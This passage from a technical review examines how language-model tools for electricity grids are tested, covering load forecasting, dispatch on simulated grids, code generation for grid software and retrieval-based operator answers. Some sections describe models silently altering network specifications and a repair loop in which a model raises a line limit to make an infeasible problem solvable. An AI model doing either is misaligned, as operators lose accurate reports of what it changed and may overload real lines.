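|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three days from the Colorado buildings | 9.87% | 23.02% | 10.11% | 17.21% |
| Hawaii, then the three days | 9.73% | 12.62% | 9.38% | 10.93% |
| Washington, then the three days | 9.01% | 9.72% | 7.91% | 8.31% |
| 70% of a year from the Colorado buildings | 7.98% | 8.11% | 7.82% | 4.02% |

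BlackInter's advantage is large when there is very little training data, and it shrinks as data accumulate. With most of a year's data from the hotels, a network designed for groups of related buildings has about half BlackInter's error. A regional grid operator has many years of records, so its situation is much closer to the test with the most data than to the one with the least.

Even the first row is weaker evidence for language models than it seems. All four rival models are neural networks, which tend to do badly with three days of training. The study omits the natural competitor, a rule such as "the same as this hour yesterday". None of the models could have learned that rule, because an 18-hour window doesn't reach back to the same hour of the previous day. Zhou and Wang also test BlackInter with parts removed. Without the layer for neighbouring buildings, for example, the error for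 homes rises from 9.87% to 10.61%. But they never remove the language model, so the results don't separate its contribution from that of the layers around it.

The results also don't transfer directly to a whole grid. A household's demand jumps when someone turns on an oven, but such jumps largely cancel out across a million households. If 1,000 equal buildings had independent errors of 10%, the typical error in their total would be about 0.3%. But an unexpected heat wave raises demand in all of them at once, so the resulting errors don't cancel. Grid forecasting therefore consists mostly of predicting these shared changes in demand, which a building study tests least.

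*MVLFLM*, which adapts the Llama 2-7B model, comes closer to a grid operator's problem because its four datasets range from the transmission network down to individual consumers. It reports that performance falls by 9.07% on average on parts of the grid that weren't in its training data. If that is a relative change, an error of 2% would become about 2.2%, which is a good result for a forecaster with no local training. The error in any one place could still be much larger than the average.

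Another study, *Large Language Model-Assisted Load Forecasting Methods for Integrated Energy Systems*, forecasts electricity, heating and cooling demand with data from a university in Arizona. Its mean absolute error for electricity is 8.06% lower than that of Time-LLM, an earlier method that also puts trainable layers around a frozen language model. The new method is Time-LLM with added components that select the most useful inputs and improve the prompt. The lower error is therefore evidence that these components help, but the comparison does not test whether the language model itself makes the forecasts more accurate.

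These methods can't be ranked fairly because their errors were measured in different places and years and over different forecast horizons. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) decline to rank language-model applications for the same reason in *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems*, a review from the research institute of China Southern Power Grid.

### Removing the language model

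The simplest way to find out what a component contributes is to remove it and rerun the test, which is called an ablation. Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, did this to three popular forecasting methods, Time-LLM, CALF and OneFitsAll. They either removed the language model or replaced it with a single small layer of one of two kinds. They tested each version on 13 datasets with two error measures, giving 26 comparisons per method. At least one simplified version beat the original in all 26 comparisons for Time-LLM, 22 for CALF and 19 for OneFitsAll.

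These counts make the language models look somewhat worse than they were. Each had to beat three simplified versions to win a comparison, so if all four versions were equally good, the original would win only about a quarter of the time, or six or seven out of 26. OneFitsAll won seven. The results suggest that the language model added nothing measurable, although it used much more computing time. On the one dataset of electricity use, hourly figures for 321 customers, removing the language model from Time-LLM made its mean absolute error about 4% worse, while replacing it with one small layer of a transformer, the type of network that language models are built from, made the error about 2% better. Tan and colleagues also shuffled the order of the inputs and found no appreciable change in performance, which would be surprising if the language model were tracking how demand develops over time.

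Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Tokenizer Bias to Backbone Capability* that small datasets can't settle the question. They built three networks with the same design around GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, but gave them different weights. One kept the weights GPT-2 had learned from text, one had weights that pass the input through almost unchanged, and one had weights learned from a large collection of time series. After they were retrained on small public datasets, all three forecast about equally well. The small layers at each end had adapted so closely to the data that the network between them hardly mattered, and removing it would therefore prove little.

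To fix this, they trained the end layers on a large collection of series and then tested the model on data it had never seen, which is a fairer test of the language model. Zhang and colleagues found that it showed some promise but didn't consistently beat models trained on large amounts of time-series data.

The strongest defence of using language models for forecasting is *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting* (Qiu, Tong and colleagues, 2026), which used 62 datasets with more than 8 billion observations and kept seven datasets out of training. It compared a full GPT-2 with its learned weights, the same network with random weights, and a version with no language model. In the design that keeps the language model frozen, the learned weights gave the lowest error on six of the ten familiar datasets and six of the seven new ones. Random weights always did worse than no language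 model, so removing the language model gave the lowest error on the other four familiar datasets. The evidence for keeping it therefore comes mainly from the new datasets.

Those seven datasets include wind and solar power, traffic and share prices, but none records electricity demand. The study makes it more plausible that a language model could help a forecaster adapt to a new region, but this still has to be shown for demand. Using a larger language model doesn't reliably improve results. *Fusing Large Language Models with Temporal Transformers for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) reports that error rose as larger and newer models replaced GPT-2. Zhou and Wang found that error fell when they moved from a Llama model with about 3 billion parameters to one with 7 billion.

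### Purpose-built forecasters and simple methods

A language model may improve the forecasting system it is part of and still be less accurate than a model built for forecasting. Time-series foundation models learn from large, varied collections of measurements and can forecast a new series without further training. Qiu and colleagues compared their frozen design with three of these, Chronos, UniTS and Moirai, and had lower error on five of the seven new datasets. Moirai was slightly better on the other two. The three foundation models date from 2024, and Xu and colleagues list newer ones such as Chronos-2 and Timer-S1. They found little evidence in their survey that language-model components improve on dedicated forecasters, which are usually far smaller. One dedicated forecaster in the survey has 2.6 million parameters, compared with 7 billion in Zhou and Wang's language model.

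Every test should also include simple methods for comparison. Xu and colleagues note that a well-tuned single-layer linear model matched many leading transformer forecasters. They also cite work in which language models given only a prompt did worse than statistical methods and were sensitive to small changes in the input. A grid operator that tests a language model only against other neural networks could pay for a complicated tool that forecasts less accurately than a regression on temperature, hour and day of the week.

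Much of this evidence concerns old language models such as GPT-2, which dates from 2019 and is a poor guide to today's question-answering tools. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) tests current leading models by prompting them directly on problems where some future conditions are known, such as a planned price change. The language models beat time-series foundation models that can also use this information, even when the future values fell outside the range of the past data.

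This is the best reason to keep testing language models as forecasters, because operators need help most when the coming day is unlike past days. The benchmark doesn't cover electricity demand, though, so it doesn't show how well such a model would forecast demand on a grid's hottest day on record. Rojas and colleagues likewise conclude that language-model forecasts need to be validated for each task.

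### Why average error is the wrong requirement

In an illustrative system with a peak load of 60,000 megawatts, an average forecast error of 2% amounts to 1,200 megawatts at the peak, which ordinary reserves can cover. But the same forecast could be 5% too low on the hottest afternoon, an error of 3,000 megawatts. With 2,500 megawatts in reserve, the system would be 500 megawatts short even with no generator broken down.

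Forecasts that are too low in a few dangerous hours barely change a model's mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) for the year. Suppose a model has a MAPE of 2.000% over the 8,760 hours of a year and is 5% too low in the 20 most dangerous hours. If the developers removed those 20 errors, the MAPE would fall only to 1.989%. A rival model that reduced its MAPE from 2.000% to 1.980% by forecasting mild spring nights more accurately would score better but do nothing for reliability.

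The requirement should instead limit the number of failures that matter, as the earlier limit of one shortfall beyond the reserve per year does. A year of held-out data can't confirm that a model meets this limit, because a model that averages three such misses a year still has about a 5% chance of making none in a one-year test. Zhou and Wang's main test lasted only six days, and the held-out fifth of Tan and colleagues' electricity dataset covers about seven months.

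Grid operators also need to know how uncertain each forecast is. If the model gives a 90% level for each day's peak, demand should exceed that level on about 36 days a year. Forecasters call a model calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often events occur. If all 36 days fall in July and August, the model is still calibrated over the year, but demand exceeds its 90% level on more than half the days in those two months. Testers therefore have to check calibration separately for hot days, cold days and holidays.

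The three most detailed studies here, by Zhou and Wang, Tan and colleagues, and Qiu and colleagues, don't test whether a model can predict a reliable range. They all score a single predicted value for each hour, using measures that treat high and low misses alike. Developers can get a range from a language model by running it many times and looking at the spread of answers, but even a wide spread may not match the actual uncertainty. Pinball loss at the 90% and 99% levels, with separate results for the days when the grid is most strained, would be a much better basis for approval than a more precise MAPE figure.

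### Conditions missing from the tests

Zhou and Wang use demand for a typical meteorological year, which combines months chosen to represent normal weather and so leaves out the worst heat waves and cold snaps. Their additional summer test, on ten days in late July, has the same limitation, so it shows that the method works in warm weather but not whether it works in dangerous weather.

When a grid operator disconnects customers during a storm, metered demand falls below the amount of power people want. Scoring against metered demand would make a correct forecast of what people wanted look too high, and could give an excellent score to a model that forecast too low. Testers have to add the disconnected demand back, or at least exclude those hours from the average and examine them by hand.

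New data centres cause a different problem, because they can change demand in ways the local record has never shown. If one that draws 500 megawatts opens on Monday, a forecaster that relies on history will be 500 megawatts too low until it adjusts. A language model could read the connection notice and add the load in advance, but its forecast would be too high if the opening slipped or the site started at a tenth of its full power. Tests should therefore include delayed and partial openings. *HyperLoad* (2025) uses a language model to forecast the cooling load inside data centres. That may help their operators, but it doesn't test how well a grid operator can predict the arrival of new data centres.

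Language models also bring a risk that older forecasters mostly avoid, because their training text may describe the period held out for testing, as with replays of famous blackouts. If the prompt names Texas and a date in February 2021, a model may use what its training text said about that week's winter storm and blackouts, which no forecaster knew about the month before. Text that the system looks up during the test can leak the answer in the same way. An article published on Wednesday about Tuesday's record demand would make the system's forecast for Tuesday look more accurate than it should. Xu and colleagues therefore want systems to exclude anything that wasn't available when the forecast was due. Removing place names and dates from the prompt reduces leaks from what the model learned in training, and testing on demand from after its training ended helps more. Shadow operation avoids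 the problem because the system forecasts demand that hasn't occurred yet.

Forecasting systems should also be tested on bad input data. Xu and colleagues report conflicting results on noisy inputs. One study found that added noise improved forecasts, while another found that small disturbances made them much worse. Control rooms regularly deal with stuck meters and missing readings, so testers should create these faults in the held-out data and measure how much the forecast changes. If the system reads news and social media, they should also plant a false report, for example of an evacuation. Someone could post such a report deliberately, and if the forecast dropped by 3,000 megawatts in response, the next day's plan would include too few generators.

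The most important missing comparison is with the forecast the grid operator already uses. Research baselines are usually public models. A production forecast may combine several methods and weather services, and staff have spent years correcting its local faults. Beating a public model by 8% is therefore weak evidence that a new tool would beat the production forecast. For a fair comparison, the grid operator needs archived copies of its own forecasts and the weather forecasts they relied on, as issued each day.

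A language model can be useful even if its forecast isn't the most accurate in this comparison. If two forecasts each have a typical error of 1,200 megawatts and their errors are independent, their average has a typical error of about 850. The model's forecast could also serve as a check, with an alert to staff when the two forecasts differ by more than the reserve. Both uses depend on the forecasts having large errors on different days. If both use the same weather forecast and it misses a heat wave, they will agree and both be too low.

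## Dispatch and scheduling: tests on simulated grids

Researchers test dispatch tools on simulated grids because they can't check an unused schedule against historical records, as they can check a load forecast against recorded demand. Most of these grids are standard test networks that engineers share, such as the IEEE 118-bus system, where a bus is a point at which lines, generators or customers connect. Software computes the flows, voltages and costs that a schedule would produce, and a conventional solver usually finds the cheapest valid schedule for comparison.

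### Who does the calculation

The experiments divide the work between the language model and other software in different ways, and this largely determines what goes wrong.

In the most direct design, the model writes the schedule itself, either as a set-point (the output in megawatts) for each generator or as a list of equipment to switch. The typical failure is a schedule that breaks a limit or doesn't match demand.

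In another design, the model turns a request into an optimisation problem and a conventional solver solves it. The solver enforces every constraint it receives, which mostly eliminates arithmetic errors, but it cannot enforce a constraint the model left out.

The model can also write a program that runs existing grid software, for example to find the most heavily loaded line after an outage. Many such programs crash because they call a function that the software doesn't have. Others run but load the wrong network or read the wrong column of the results.

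The most dangerous output is one that runs and passes the checks but is still wrong, because people are least likely to notice the error. If a program crashes or a solver reports no solution, the failure is visible and the operator has nothing to act on. A schedule that breaks a limit looks usable, but a check that includes the limit will reject it.

A grid with two generators is enough to show all of these. Generator A produces power at \$20 per megawatt-hour and generator B at \$40. All the demand, 300 megawatts, is at B, and the line from A to B can carry 200 megawatts. Suppose either generator could supply the whole 300. The problem is then

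$$\min\; 20P_A + 40P_B \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_A + P_B = 300, \quad P_A \le 200$$

The right answer uses as much of the cheap power as the line can carry, which is 200 megawatts from A and 100 from B, at \$8,000 an hour. Here is what happens if the model makes a mistake in writing the problem down:

| Mistake | A (MW) | B (MW) | Cost the solver reports | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 100 | \$8,000/h | Correct |
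| B's capacity typed as 10 MW | none | none | none | The solver finds no solution, because 200 + 10 is less than 300 |
| Line limit left out | 300 | 0 | \$6,000/h | Overloads the line by 100 MW; a check of line flows catches it |
| Outdated line limit of 250 MW, which the check also uses | 250 | 50 | \$7,000/h | Passes the check and overloads the line by 50 MW |
| The two prices swapped | 0 | 300 | \$6,000/h | Breaks no limit, but really costs \$12,000/h |

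Both overloads look cheaper than the correct schedule, so a test that ranked tools by cost alone would favor the tools that produced them. The schedule based on swapped prices is safe but wasteful, so it would pass even a perfect check of physical limits. The outdated limit is more serious because the check relies on the same faulty data as the model, so it approves an overload even when it works as designed.

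### Schedules written by the model

Mohammadi, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Solving Economic Dispatch Problem*, tested the direct design on 19 generators from the 118-bus system. They used a conventional solver to find the cheapest dispatch at five levels of demand between 700 and 6,500 megawatts. They then gave the language model these five solutions, but not the generators' limits or cost coefficients, and asked it for a dispatch at a new level. They tested OpenAI's o1, its o3-mini at two settings, and DeepSeek's R1 on ten new levels each, with two styles of prompt.

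Most of the schedules cost about 4% more than the solver's, a few cost 10 to 13% more, and those for the two lowest levels of demand cost 15 to 18% more. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute the poor results at low demand to the models scaling up the nearest example linearly.

Another possible cause, suggested by the study's own cost data, is that the comparison counted fixed costs for the models' schedules but not for the solver's. Each generator has a fixed hourly cost as well as one that depends on its output. The fixed costs come to \$2,730 for all 19 generators, and the costs quoted in the examples leave them out. At 727 megawatts, the cheapest possible dispatch costs about \$18,430 without fixed costs, so adding them only to the models' schedules would make a perfect schedule appear about 15% too expensive. The reported errors at that level are 14.8 to 16.7%.

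If this is what happened, the schedules were better than the published figures suggest, but less impressive as optimisation. For a demand of 3,747 megawatts, which lies between the solved examples at 3,600 and 5,050, mixing those two schedules in proportion costs about 0.4% more than the optimum, and the fixed costs would raise the apparent error to about 3.6%. Three of the four models had an error of 3.58% at that demand with one of the prompts. Such a mixture always meets demand and respects every generator's limits, because both examples do, and a spreadsheet can calculate it. The study doesn't compare the models' schedules with these mixtures.

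The test also contains no power lines. Despite the network's name, the task was only to find 19 numbers with the right total. Some models didn't match the total exactly, though o1 and R1 came close. Each answer took a few minutes, which is too slow for a dispatch that repeats every five minutes. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?* (2026) sets the harder task of producing complete optimal power flow solutions, which include the network. Its main score is the percentage of constraints a solution satisfies. This is a poor guide to safety, because a schedule that satisfies 199 of 200 constraints scores 99.5% and may still overload a line.

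Schedules written directly by a language model look better where operators lack the data for a proper optimisation. *Large Language Model as An Operator* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies voltage control on a distribution network, the lower-voltage part of the grid that delivers power to customers. Solar panels raise the voltage at midday, and evening demand lowers it. A day ahead, the operator plans when to adjust a transformer and switch five capacitors, knowing only the expected hourly totals for demand and solar output. The model, Qwen-Plus, makes this plan after seeing the plans, reasoning and results from similar past days. After each day, it revises its plan in up to three rounds against a simulator, and the software stores the revision if it beats the older examples.

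On a simulated network of 141 buses, the method left voltages outside their limits 0.139% of the time over 30 test days, compared with 12.5% when nobody adjusted anything. Most of this improvement came from the past days. Without them, the same model had a violation rate of 13.3%, slightly worse than doing nothing. A simple program that copies the plan from the most similar stored day would therefore be an important comparison, but the study compares the full method only with reduced versions of itself and with no control.

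Thirty days is also a short test. The simulation ran in quarter-hour steps, and the 0.139% violation rate matches 4 of the 2,880 steps. Steps on the same day follow the same plan, so the number of days is a better count of independent trials. Even if all four violations fell on one day, the true share of days with violations could be as high as about 15%.

A wildfire shutoff puts operators under much more time pressure. Utilities switch off some lines in dangerous weather so that they can't start fires, and the remaining lines have to carry more power. Opening, or switching off, another line can sometimes relieve an overload by forcing power onto other paths. Chehade and Zhu (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, trained GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to choose up to three more lines to open on the 118-bus system, which has 186 lines.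 They generated 200 shutoff scenarios, some for training and some for testing, and used a solver to find the best plan for each with a simplified calculation that ignores voltage. They first trained the model to imitate the solver's plans, then trained it on 440 pairs of plans, each marked to show which plan gave better voltages in a full calculation.

Before training, the model's plans failed the full power-flow calculation in half the scenarios, meaning that the software found no workable state of the grid. Training cut the failure rate to less than 10%. A small conventional neural network, trained on the same solver plans, failed least often, although its plans were occasionally very expensive. The language model with the extra voltage training had the lowest typical voltage penalty. That comparison leaves out the worst cases, because it covers only the scenarios in which the plans of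 all three trained models passed the full calculation.

Software checks that each plan has the right format, opens only lines that are still in service and opens no more than three. An optional step generates several plans and uses power-flow calculations to choose among them, which seems essential for real use. The model's input describes which lines are out and how they are grouped, but leaves out numerical parameters. These apparently include demand and line ratings, so the model would have no basis for recommending different switching on a hot afternoon than on a mild evening.

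Some tests of dispatch models grade written answers rather than schedules. *GAIA* (2024), which also appeared in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, presents a family of language models trained for power dispatch. One of its tests grades the models' answers on black start, which means restoring a grid after a total blackout, for factuality, logic, safety and stability. The largest GAIA model scored 8.3 for factuality, well above the 6.1 of LLaMA2, a general model of the same size, but GPT-4 beat it on all four grades. The safety grades hardly differed between models. The smallest GAIA model got the same 9.57 as GPT-4, even though it had the worst grade for logic, 5.7. Restoring a grid depends on doing things in the right order, so a safety grade that ignores bad logic is little help in judging which answer an operator could follow.

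### Problems written for a solver

Language models produce much better schedules when a solver does the arithmetic. In tests by Rojas and colleagues on schedules for charging electric cars, a language model that called a solver matched the optimum, while the model alone left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much energy undelivered.

*From Natural Language to Solver-Ready Power System Optimization* (Hu, Zhao and Yue, 2025) applies this design to unit commitment, using GPT-4. The user describes the generators, demand and rules in text. The model turns this into a structured list of parameters, which software checks for mistakes such as a minimum output above the maximum. The model then writes the optimisation problem from a template, and a commercial solver solves it. If the solver finds no solution, or the schedule doesn't match the user's description, the model gets an explanation and can amend the problem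 up to five times.

The tests used computer-generated cases with 3 to 100 generators, and Hu and colleagues report 100% success. Their main measure of quality is the optimality gap,

$$\text{gap} = \frac{|z_P - z_D|}{z_P}$$

where $z_P$ is the cost of the best schedule found and $z_D$ is the solver's lower bound on what any schedule could cost. The gaps are close to zero for problems of every size. This shows that the solver did its job, but not that the model did. In the two-generator example, the version without a line limit also has a gap of zero, because \$6,000 really is the lowest cost for the problem as written.

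The study's other test is more informative. Hu and colleagues checked every schedule against the constraints of the original problem. This would reveal a missing constraint if the original version came from somewhere other than the model, but it wouldn't reveal swapped prices. Comparing the total cost with that of an expert's formulation would. Hu and colleagues set cases aside for this comparison, but the results they present are gaps. They also give the success rate after repair, without reporting how many problems were wrong at first.

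A repair loop can hide a real shortage. Suppose B can produce only 50 megawatts today, so the two generators can't meet demand and the solver correctly reports no solution. A model instructed to fix the problem could raise the line limit to 250, and the solver would then return a schedule of 250 and 50, which exceeds the line's actual limit. Software therefore has to compare the repaired problem with the original data, and the system has to be allowed to answer that demand cannot be met.

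In *Large Language Model Powered Automated Modeling and Optimization of Active Distribution Network*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) divide the same work among three language models for distribution networks with batteries and solar panels. The first extracts the requirements from a request such as "Minimize tomorrow's operational costs", the second writes the mathematics and the third writes the code. This makes each step easier to inspect, but an error in one step carries into the next. If the first model misses a remark that a battery is under maintenance, the other two will schedule that battery even if they make no errors of their own.

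The mathematics can also hide a problem that no one typed wrongly. The exact relation between the current, power and voltage on a line is too difficult for the solver, so the formulation replaces it with an inequality:

$$\ell \ge \frac{P^2 + Q^2}{v}$$

Here $\ell$ is the square of the current, $v$ is the square of the voltage, and $P$ and $Q$ are the two components of power flow. In a real line the two sides are equal. If they differ in the solver's schedule, the schedule describes a current that can't occur. Human engineers use this simplification too, and know to check that the two sides are equal.

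*TDMOpt* (2026) describes a dispatch system with a suitable check. After the solver finishes, ordinary software tests the schedule for power balance, voltage and line limits, reserves, battery charge, and consistency between the transmission and distribution levels. If the schedule was based on a simplified network, the software also runs a more detailed power-flow calculation. When a test fails, the system identifies which requirement was badly formulated and sends the model back to revise that part.

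Checks of this kind aren't yet routine in research on language models and optimisation. *Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2025), a systematic review covering many fields besides electricity, counted nine studies that focused on validating formulations or solutions. For grid tools, *ProOPF* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) now provides 121 optimal power flow requests with correct code written by experts. Testers can therefore check whether a model's formulation matches a correct answer, as well as whether the solver accepted it.

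### Programs written for grid software

The largest experiment on any of these designs is PowerCodeBench, from *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation* (Wu, Wang and Fan, 2026). It has 2,000 requests on 39 networks with between 4 and 9,241 buses, and the language model must answer each request by writing a program for pandapower, an open-source grid simulator. In one request, the model has to find the most heavily loaded line on a 30-bus network through an N-1 analysis, add a 14-megawatt generator, take that line out and report the highest resulting loading. The answer is a single number, which counts as correct if it is within about 1% of the value from a verified program.

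Without help, the six open-weight models with at least 32 billion parameters got 4 to 15% of the requests right at the first attempt, and four hosted models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek got 4 to 24%. Most programs crashed. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, about 73% of programs failed to run, 12% gave a wrong number and 14% gave the right one, so nearly half of the numbers it produced were wrong.

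Wu and colleagues then supplied the relevant pages of the software's manual with each request and allowed up to three rounds of repair. Llama-405B, the best model, improved from 13% to 69%, GPT-5.4-mini from 24% to 62%, and Claude Haiku from 10% to 64%. Part of the gain depends on help that a control room wouldn't have. When a program ran but gave a wrong number, the benchmark checked it against the correct answer and prompted the model to try again, without revealing that answer. When only crashes and unreadable output triggered repairs, Llama-405B reached 65%.

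Repair also changes the kind of error that remains. Under plain repair, where the model is given only the result of running its own program, the share of programs that run rises faster than the share that are correct. An operator would see fewer crashes, which feels like improvement, but more of the remaining failures would be programs that run and return a wrong answer.

Two power engineers independently classified 100 failures by cause and agreed on 97. In nearly half, the model called a function or attribute that doesn't exist, and in 11 to 13 more it misused a real one. In another 28 it got the engineering wrong, for instance by leaving out an analysis or using the wrong network. When the model had the manual, calls to nonexistent functions and attributes became less common, and engineering errors became the largest group. This makes sense, because a manual explains how to call a function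 but not which study would answer the operator's question.

The most important result for safety comes from Wu and colleagues' audit of 610 programs whose numerical answers had been counted as right. They estimate that only 81.5% of these programs had performed the requested analysis. The rest used the wrong network or solver, skipped a change, or read the wrong table. If the same share held for Llama-405B, which got 69% of requests right, it would have answered about 56% correctly using the requested analysis. A wrong method that gives an acceptable number in one grid state may not do so in another.

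A wrong analysis can easily pass the 1% tolerance. Suppose the request is to open a lightly loaded line and report the lowest voltage on the network. If the program omits the first step, the voltage it reports may still be within 1% of the correct value. A tolerance ten times tighter removed about two in five of the wrong analyses and less than 2% of the good ones, but an operator can use it only with a trusted value to compare against. Automatic inspection of the programs caught about nine in ten wrong analyses, though more than half of its alarms were false or unconfirmed. Wu and colleagues therefore want an expert to review every output that concerns switching or protection.

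The study tested open-weight and mid-priced models from early 2026 or before, so the most capable models would probably score higher. Extra reasoning raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 60% to 68% on a sample of 200 requests. The study doesn't show whether stronger models also perform the wrong analysis less often.

Other work has found similar errors. *PFAgent* (2026) cites tests in which general-purpose models "silently alter network specifications" even in simple power-flow programs. In *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026), four language-model agents studied outages using established software and did well overall, but one missed a critical contingency. Agents also gave cost priority over outages for which no workable dispatch existed, because the prompt mentioned cost first. Any grid engineer would know that such outages could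 mean a blackout. The study proposes adding this kind of knowledge to the documents the agents search, but a fixed software rule that always puts infeasible cases first would be more dependable.

### What each study counted

The published success rates can't be compared with each other, because the studies looked for different failures:

| Study | Simulated grid | Visible failures | Broken limits | Output that runs and is wrong | N-1 security of the result |
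|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammadi and colleagues | 19 generators, no lines | Not counted | Generator limits and power balance | Only as extra cost | Not tested |
| Yang and colleagues, voltage control | 141 buses | Not counted | Voltage limits | Not counted | Not tested |
| Chehade and Zhu | 118 buses, 186 lines | Plans for which the power-flow calculation fails | A penalty for voltage deviations, in the cases where all trained models succeed | Only as extra cost | Not tested |
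| *GAIA*, black start | None | Not counted | Not counted | Grades for written answers | Not tested |
| Hu and colleagues | 3 to 100 generators | Kept separate from the quality results | Constraints of the original problem | Not measured by the optimality gap | Not tested |
| Wu and colleagues | 39 networks, up to 9,241 buses | Crashes | Not scored | Wrong values, and an audit of matching ones | Only as an analysis to program |

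Only Wu and colleagues rechecked results that had appeared correct, and they found that about a fifth were not. Similar checks in the other studies would probably have found some errors too.

### From a test network to a real grid

The Texas grid has about 1,250 generating units, compared with 19 in the direct dispatch experiment and 100 in the largest unit commitment cases. Size matters most when the model writes the schedule itself. At one set-point per unit every five minutes, it would write 360,000 a day, and an error rate of one in 10,000 would make 36 of them wrong. Conventional solvers already handle grids of this size, which is another reason to have them calculate the set-points. The model still has to describe the problem correctly, and a real problem includes hundreds of temporary outages and local rules that the test cases lack.

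Clean data may inflate the results even more. A test network comes as a file in which every rating and connection is correct by definition, and the model, the solver and the check all use that file. Most of these experiments therefore exclude the error in the two-generator example, where the model and the check share an outdated limit. Wrong inputs on a real grid may go unnoticed for months, as they did at ERCOT. Testers could plant such errors by giving the model and its check last season's ratings, simulating the grid with the current ones, and counting the overloads the check misses.

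The number of trials is also far too small for the stricter uses. The earlier illustration allowed an error rate of 0.01% for five-minute dispatch behind a strong check, which would take 31,500 independent clean trials to show. The direct dispatch experiment has ten levels of demand, and the voltage experiment has 30 days. Chehade and Zhu had 200 scenarios before they set some aside for training, and even a failure rate of 1% would be a hundred times the allowance. Wu and colleagues generated their 2,000 requests from 54 templates, so the requests are worth far fewer than 2,000 independent ones. Luck in a single run isn't the problem there, because the average score barely moved when they repeated a sample of their tests ten times.

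None of the experiments that produced a schedule or switching plan tested whether the grid would survive the loss of another element. In the two-generator example, the "right" dispatch is the cheapest within today's limits, but it fails this N-1 test because it sends 200 megawatts over a single line. If that line trips, B has to raise its output from 100 to 300 megawatts almost at once, or customers lose power. The omission is most worrying for wildfire switching, where every line the model opens removes a path that the grid might need after the next fault.

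The tests that do involve contingencies measure whether a model can analyse or repair them. In PowerCodeBench, all the open-weight models with 70 to 120 billion parameters got at least half of the contingency screening requests right with full assistance, but not all reached 70%. Rojas and colleagues gave an agent 39 cases on networks of 14, 30 and 57 buses in which an outage had pushed the grid outside its limits, and the agent fully repaired 17. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) goes beyond N-1 by testing the loss of two elements together on a 39-bus network. It gives each agent a fixed number of simulations, so the agent has to choose which pairs to examine, and it requires evidence for every claim. Its calculation covers line loading but not voltage. A grid can also stay within all such limits and still become unstable in the seconds after a fault. Meng and colleagues point out that a conclusion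 about stability needs a model of how the grid behaves over time.

A control room would run a model's schedule through its existing contingency analysis before using it, so these gaps don't rule out every use. An engineer could reasonably let a model draft a formulation or a study program, then review it and run the result through the usual software with separately maintained ratings. The experiments give no comparable support for sending a model's own set-points or switching plans to the grid. A convincing test would use a year of a grid operator's archived cases, including their original outages and data errors, and check every schedule against the full list of contingencies.

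## Operator questions and data retrieval: benchmark tests

A power-flow calculation can show that a schedule overloads a line, but there is no equivalent calculation for detecting an answer that quotes the wrong procedure. Developers mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, to measure how often a question-answering tool is wrong. Most published benchmarks on electric power test what a language model remembers from training. Few test whether the model can find the right passage or reading, report it accurately, and decline to answer if it finds nothing.

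### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose line B is carrying more than its normal rating, the load it can carry indefinitely. Lines can usually carry somewhat more for a limited time, and the control room's procedures set that time. An operator types "how long to get B back under limit?" A retrieval-augmented tool handles the question roughly like this:

1. The model interprets the question and rewrites it as a search. It may choose the wrong line, if two substations each have a line B, or the wrong kind of limit.
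2. The search ranks the stored passages. Meng and colleagues warn that a standard found this way may be the wrong version, or may apply to another region or voltage level.
3. The software puts the top few passages into the prompt. If an exception for hot days is in the next passage down, the model never receives it.
4. The model writes the answer. It may say "15 minutes after the alarm" when the passage says 15 minutes after the overload began.
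5. The tool adds a citation. The passage it names may exist but not support the answer.

If the operator asks how heavily B is loaded now, the model writes a database query instead of running the search. The query can run without an error and still return yesterday's reading, or a value in amperes that the model reports as megawatts.

If each of the five steps goes right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole answer is right only about 95% of the time. To meet the earlier illustration's 0.07% error limit for switching questions, each step could fail only about once in 7,000 questions. A score for the final answer doesn't show which step failed, and a better model won't fix a bad search. EPRI Journal, the magazine of the industry's research institute, therefore advises utilities that turn on retrieval to check its quality separately.

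### What a score can mean

An answer is correct if it is true for this grid today, and faithful if it agrees with the material in the prompt. *PS-HalluBench* (Chowdhury, Rahman and Li, 2026) similarly distinguishes factuality failures, which contradict verifiable facts, from faithfulness failures, which contradict the supplied information. A model that overlooks the retrieved passage and gives the right answer from memory is correct but unfaithful. The operator then gets a true answer with a citation that doesn't support it, and can't tell when a later answer from memory is false.

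Testing abstention requires measuring both how often the tool declines questions that can't be answered from its sources and how often it answers those that can. A tool that refuses every question would get a perfect score on the first measure but would be useless.

Consistency means giving the same answer when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. A tool can be perfectly consistent and still wrong every time. Average accuracy doesn't show how consistent a tool is. Suppose testers ask every question in ten wordings and the tool gets 90% right overall. It might be right on every wording of nine questions in ten and always wrong on the tenth, which probably points to a faulty document that someone can fix. Or it might be right on nine wordings of every question, in which case any answer could be wrong depending on how the operator phrased the question.

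### A superseded procedure

Suppose version 6 of the overload procedure gave operators 30 minutes to bring line B back below its normal rating, and version 7, in force since June, allows only 15. The tool's index holds both versions. The two passages differ by one number, so the search software gives them almost the same score, say 0.91 for version 6 and 0.90 for version 7. The tool passes only the top match, the outdated version 6, to the model.

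The tool replies that the operator has 30 minutes to return line B below its normal rating, and cites section 4.2 of the overload procedure. The operator spends eight minutes arranging a change in generation, which takes another 20 minutes to bring the line below its rating. While overloaded, the line heats up and sags closer to whatever is underneath it. The 30-minute limit is out of date, and the line has exceeded the current 15-minute limit by 13 minutes.

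Most measures of answer quality miss this error:

| Measure | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Pass | The answer is clear and uses the right terms |
| Relevance of the passage | Pass | The passage deals with exactly this question |
| Faithfulness | Pass | Version 6 does allow 30 minutes |
| Citation accuracy | Pass | Section 4.2 exists and supports the answer |
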